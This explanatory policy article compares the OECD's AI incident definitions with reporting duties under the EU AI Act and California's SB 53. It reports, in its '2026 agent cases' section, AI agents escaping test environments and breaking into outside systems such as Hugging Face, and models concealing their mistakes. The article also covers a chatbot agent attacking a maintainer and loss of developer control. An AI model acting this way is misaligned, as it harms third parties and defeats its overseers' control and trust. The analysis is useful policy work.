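The OECD planned to test the framework by letting people submit reports to AIM, but this had not begun as of December 2026. The methodology still describes open submissions as "currently being developed", as it did in September 2025, and lists court rulings and regulators' decisions as further sources to add later. AIM's entries already include some of the framework's details, such as industry and affected stakeholders, but models extract these from news articles, so the entries reveal little about whether people can fill in the form.

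Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey used the OECD's definition of an incident in their survey of business leaders. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents, and among those the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Respondents had to apply the definition themselves and probably did not apply it literally, since far more than 8% of companies would presumably have had an incident if trivial losses counted.

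It is less clear whether governments have adopted the framework. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists the framework as active and non-binding, but does not show that any country has built it into a national reporting system. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to try the framework and designed it to complement existing national schemes, so a government could use parts of it without formally adopting the whole. The European Commission has said it aims to align its own reporting with the OECD's work.

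## How the terms compare with legal reporting duties

Reporting duties come from laws, not from the OECD's definitions, and the main duties cover far fewer events than the OECD's term "AI incident". According to Wei and Heim, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) as of July 2025. California passed its own law in September 2025.

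### The AI Act's definition beside the OECD's

Perset and Aranda based their definitions partly on the text then proposed for the AI Act, so the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident" shares much of its wording with the Act's definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49).

| Element | OECD serious AI incident | AI Act serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event, circumstance or series of events involving the development, use or malfunction of AI | An "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system |
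| Causal link | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect |
| Health | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Serious violations of human rights, or serious breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Any infringement of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights |
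| Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued in September 2025, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification or temporary downtime. On that reading, something has to go wrong with the system. The OECD also counts harm from the "use" of a system that works as intended. If a police force violated people's rights with accurate facial recognition, that could therefore be a serious incident under the OECD's definition but arguably not under the AI Act.

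The Act also omits harm to communities, so election disinformation that breaks no law and injures nobody would probably fall outside it. On rights, however, the Act's wording is wider than the OECD's, because an infringement need not be "serious". The European Commission's draft would in effect add that requirement, by limiting reports to infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. Rejecting a single applicant for her ethnicity would meet the Act's wording but perhaps not the Commission's reading.

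Neither of the Act's reporting duties covers hazards in general, but some related EU laws do. Operators of critical infrastructure, for example, must report events that could significantly disrupt essential services, even if no disruption occurs.

### Who must report, and how fast

Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

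| Duty | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any other AI Act serious incident | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
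| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

The periods in Article 73 are maximums, and they start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that affects people's shared interests in several member states. The European Commission considers that such an infringement must also be a serious incident before Article 73 applies.

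A provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Organisations that use a high-risk system must alert its provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If they can't reach the provider, they take over its duties.

Article 73 has large exceptions. It does not cover AI in motor vehicles or aircraft. If a driverless car killed a pedestrian, the death would be a serious incident under the OECD's definition, but Article 73 would not require anyone to report it. Makers of medical devices have to report only rights infringements under the AI Act. In the Commission's draft, the same limit applies to AI that manages electricity, water or road traffic, because other laws already require reports of disruption. The infrastructure clause, which the OECD's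 wording closely follows, may therefore produce few reports.

Article 73 also has little practical effect yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into regulated products do not start until August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, providers are unlikely to have to report under it before December 2027.

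Article 55 now applies, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. There is a gap, because Article 55 covers AI *models* while Article 3(49) defines a serious incident for AI *systems*. In its draft on Article 73, the Commission acknowledges this and refers providers to a voluntary code of practice and separate guidelines. The Commission has since published a reporting template for these models. The template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

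### "Indirectly", "serious" and "irreversible"

The OECD left all three words without a test. The European Commission supplies one for each, at least for high-risk systems.

The Commission treats an incident as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have occurred in the form it did without the incident. AIID's editors apply much the same test. The incident can cause harm through a person's decision, as when a system's faulty analysis of a scan leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But the system must have been used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and unexpected errors by users don't count. The OECD's definition doesn't have this limit.

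Harm to health is serious if, for instance, it puts someone in hospital or temporarily impairs a bodily function. A psychological illness qualifies if it keeps a person from significant activities in daily life, but a few minutes of terror in a driverless car would not.

The test for property is less coherent. Damage is serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose, and it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. That suits a machine better than a bank account. However, the Commission would also consider how a loss affects someone's livelihood, so the victim's loss in the Brad Pitt scam could qualify. (No report would follow in that case unless the system behind the deepfakes was high-risk.)

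Disruption is irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure needs rebuilding, lost patient records can't be reconstructed, or a substation would take years to replace. A provider that can't tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible should send an initial report.

In its draft guidance, the European Commission quotes the OECD's definitions of an incident and a serious incident in a footnote and promises alignment with the OECD "wherever possible". So far, the two share vocabulary more than scope. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

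### California's critical safety incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it leads to harm such as death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
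- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last item requires no actual harm, so in the OECD's terms it is a hazard. California's duty is therefore broader than the AI Act's on this point, but otherwise much narrower. It has no clause on fundamental rights, and a discriminatory hiring system would never trigger it.

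New York and Illinois have laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California's.

### The 2026 agent cases

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accessed outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during testing. The best-known case, in July, involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

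The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in AIM, labels the case an incident because the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. A language model assigned the label, but the label seems right. OpenAI says its models accessed limited private data, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any cost of repairing the damage would count as harm to property. The case doesn't look like a *serious* AI incident, since there are no reports of injuries or irreversible disruption. It could also be a serious hazard if a similar escape could plausibly reach a hospital or a power grid. If an agent left its test environment without harming anyone, the escape would be only a hazard.

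It is unsettled whether the Hugging Face case met the AI Act's legal definition. OpenAI reported the case to the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. Neither OpenAI's decision to report the case nor the EU's response is an official finding that it met the definition.

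Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the case was reportable under the EU AI Act. Fischer and Presta point out that it arguably fits none of the four harms in Article 3(49). The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the case was reportable but that future cases may not be.

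Timing is also disputed. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market and that Article 55 covers only providers of marketed models, leaving a gap for internal tests of unreleased models. European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* replies, in effect, that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, is on sale in Europe. If it was already on the market during the test, the exclusion can hardly cover the whole event. But a rule about the most powerful models works poorly if an escape by unreleased models alone could do the same damage and create no clear duty to report.

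OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had filed no formal report on a separate case involving RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, involving a German-language website. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited a Commission spokesperson who confirmed a filing but would not say when it arrived.

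California's law fits the cases even less well. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met its threshold. Without deaths or injuries, only the deception clause could apply. Some conduct that OpenAI has disclosed, such as models concealing their mistakes, resembles deception, but someone would have to show that the conduct materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls its failure to cover the OpenAI case a mistake.

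### A stress test of reporting triggers

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and walked ten cases through them. The criteria ask, in order:

1. whether AI was a cause;
2. whether the case falls in an excluded domain, such as military use;
3. whether it demands immediate escalation, as with help to build weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of developer control;
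4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. what kind of harm occurred and how severe it was;
6. whether containing it requires several countries to co-operate;
7. whether permanent damage in one country affects others;
8. whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

Five cases led to escalation: a state-sponsored espionage campaign, sexual deepfakes made with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, and two Russian influence operations. An exposed database and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer each led to an alert, a lower grade that calls for sharing information. The researchers discarded three cases: an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, a case of military targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

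These results describe how the researchers' own criteria behave and are not a measured failure rate for the AI Act or SB 53. No independent party decided the right answer in each case. Escalation for severity requires level 4, but the deepfakes and the psychological harm reached only level 3 in any single category. They qualified for escalation because the researchers judged the harm in aggregate, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently.

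The paper's criticisms of the laws come mainly from reading the texts, and they are worth considering even if one rejects the test. One criticism is that most reporting triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what happened next, while the people who see the harm don't know a model was involved. The World Health Organization avoids this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The paper assesses the law as of April 2026, before the Hugging Face case, but that case supports the argument because loss of developer control would have triggered escalation at once, without debate about whether the damage was serious.

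Gomez and colleagues also object to judging cases one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm, but assessing them individually would miss the scale. The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, already requires banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The AI Act has no such rule, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident.

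Another problem is harm that doesn't occur as a distinct event, which Gomez and colleagues call a "standing condition". Their main example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They propose that developers report when the rate of harm rises abnormally, just as banks tolerate a normal level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it.

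The example is weaker evidence than they suggest. OpenAI's figure counts people who showed warning signs, many of whom might have shown them without a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. The Commission's draft requires a judgment about causation, which the researchers themselves say nobody can make for a single conversation. A rise above the normal rate would be better evidence, but developers would first have to agree on categories and collect the data continuously. The OECD's wording can cover such harm but doesn't help anyone detect it.

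### The case for narrow duties

A company that faces penalties needs to know when it must report. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that the terms in Article 3(49) are undefined or vague. A duty to report anything that could "plausibly" cause harm would be vaguer still. It would also be harder to enforce, because it is far easier for a regulator to prove that someone died than to prove that a company should have foreseen a risk.

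The European Commission says that limiting mandatory reports to serious incidents has a "filtering function", without which authorities would receive reports that call for no action. AIM finds about 32 incidents and hazards a day in the press alone. If every provider of a high-risk system reported every hazard, the important reports would be hard to find.

These are good arguments against turning the OECD's definition of a hazard into a legal duty, but they defend the present triggers less well, because a narrow rule can still be unclear. The AI Act's rights clause is hard to apply even on the Commission's narrow reading. The smallpox rule is clear, though it requires no minimum harm. DORA uses numbers that a company can check, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. SB 53 also uses numbers, but they are so high that a breach could affect 10,000 people and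 cause documented psychological harm without reaching them.

The volume of reports is also less of a concern for the few companies that build frontier models than for the many that sell high-risk systems. Lawmakers could require those few to report a short list of events, including any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's systems. OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It has also adopted a voluntary timetable for publishing straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve third parties take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no fixed limit for them. Outsiders most need a deadline in these cases. After one of its agents breached an Australian government health statistics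 portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.
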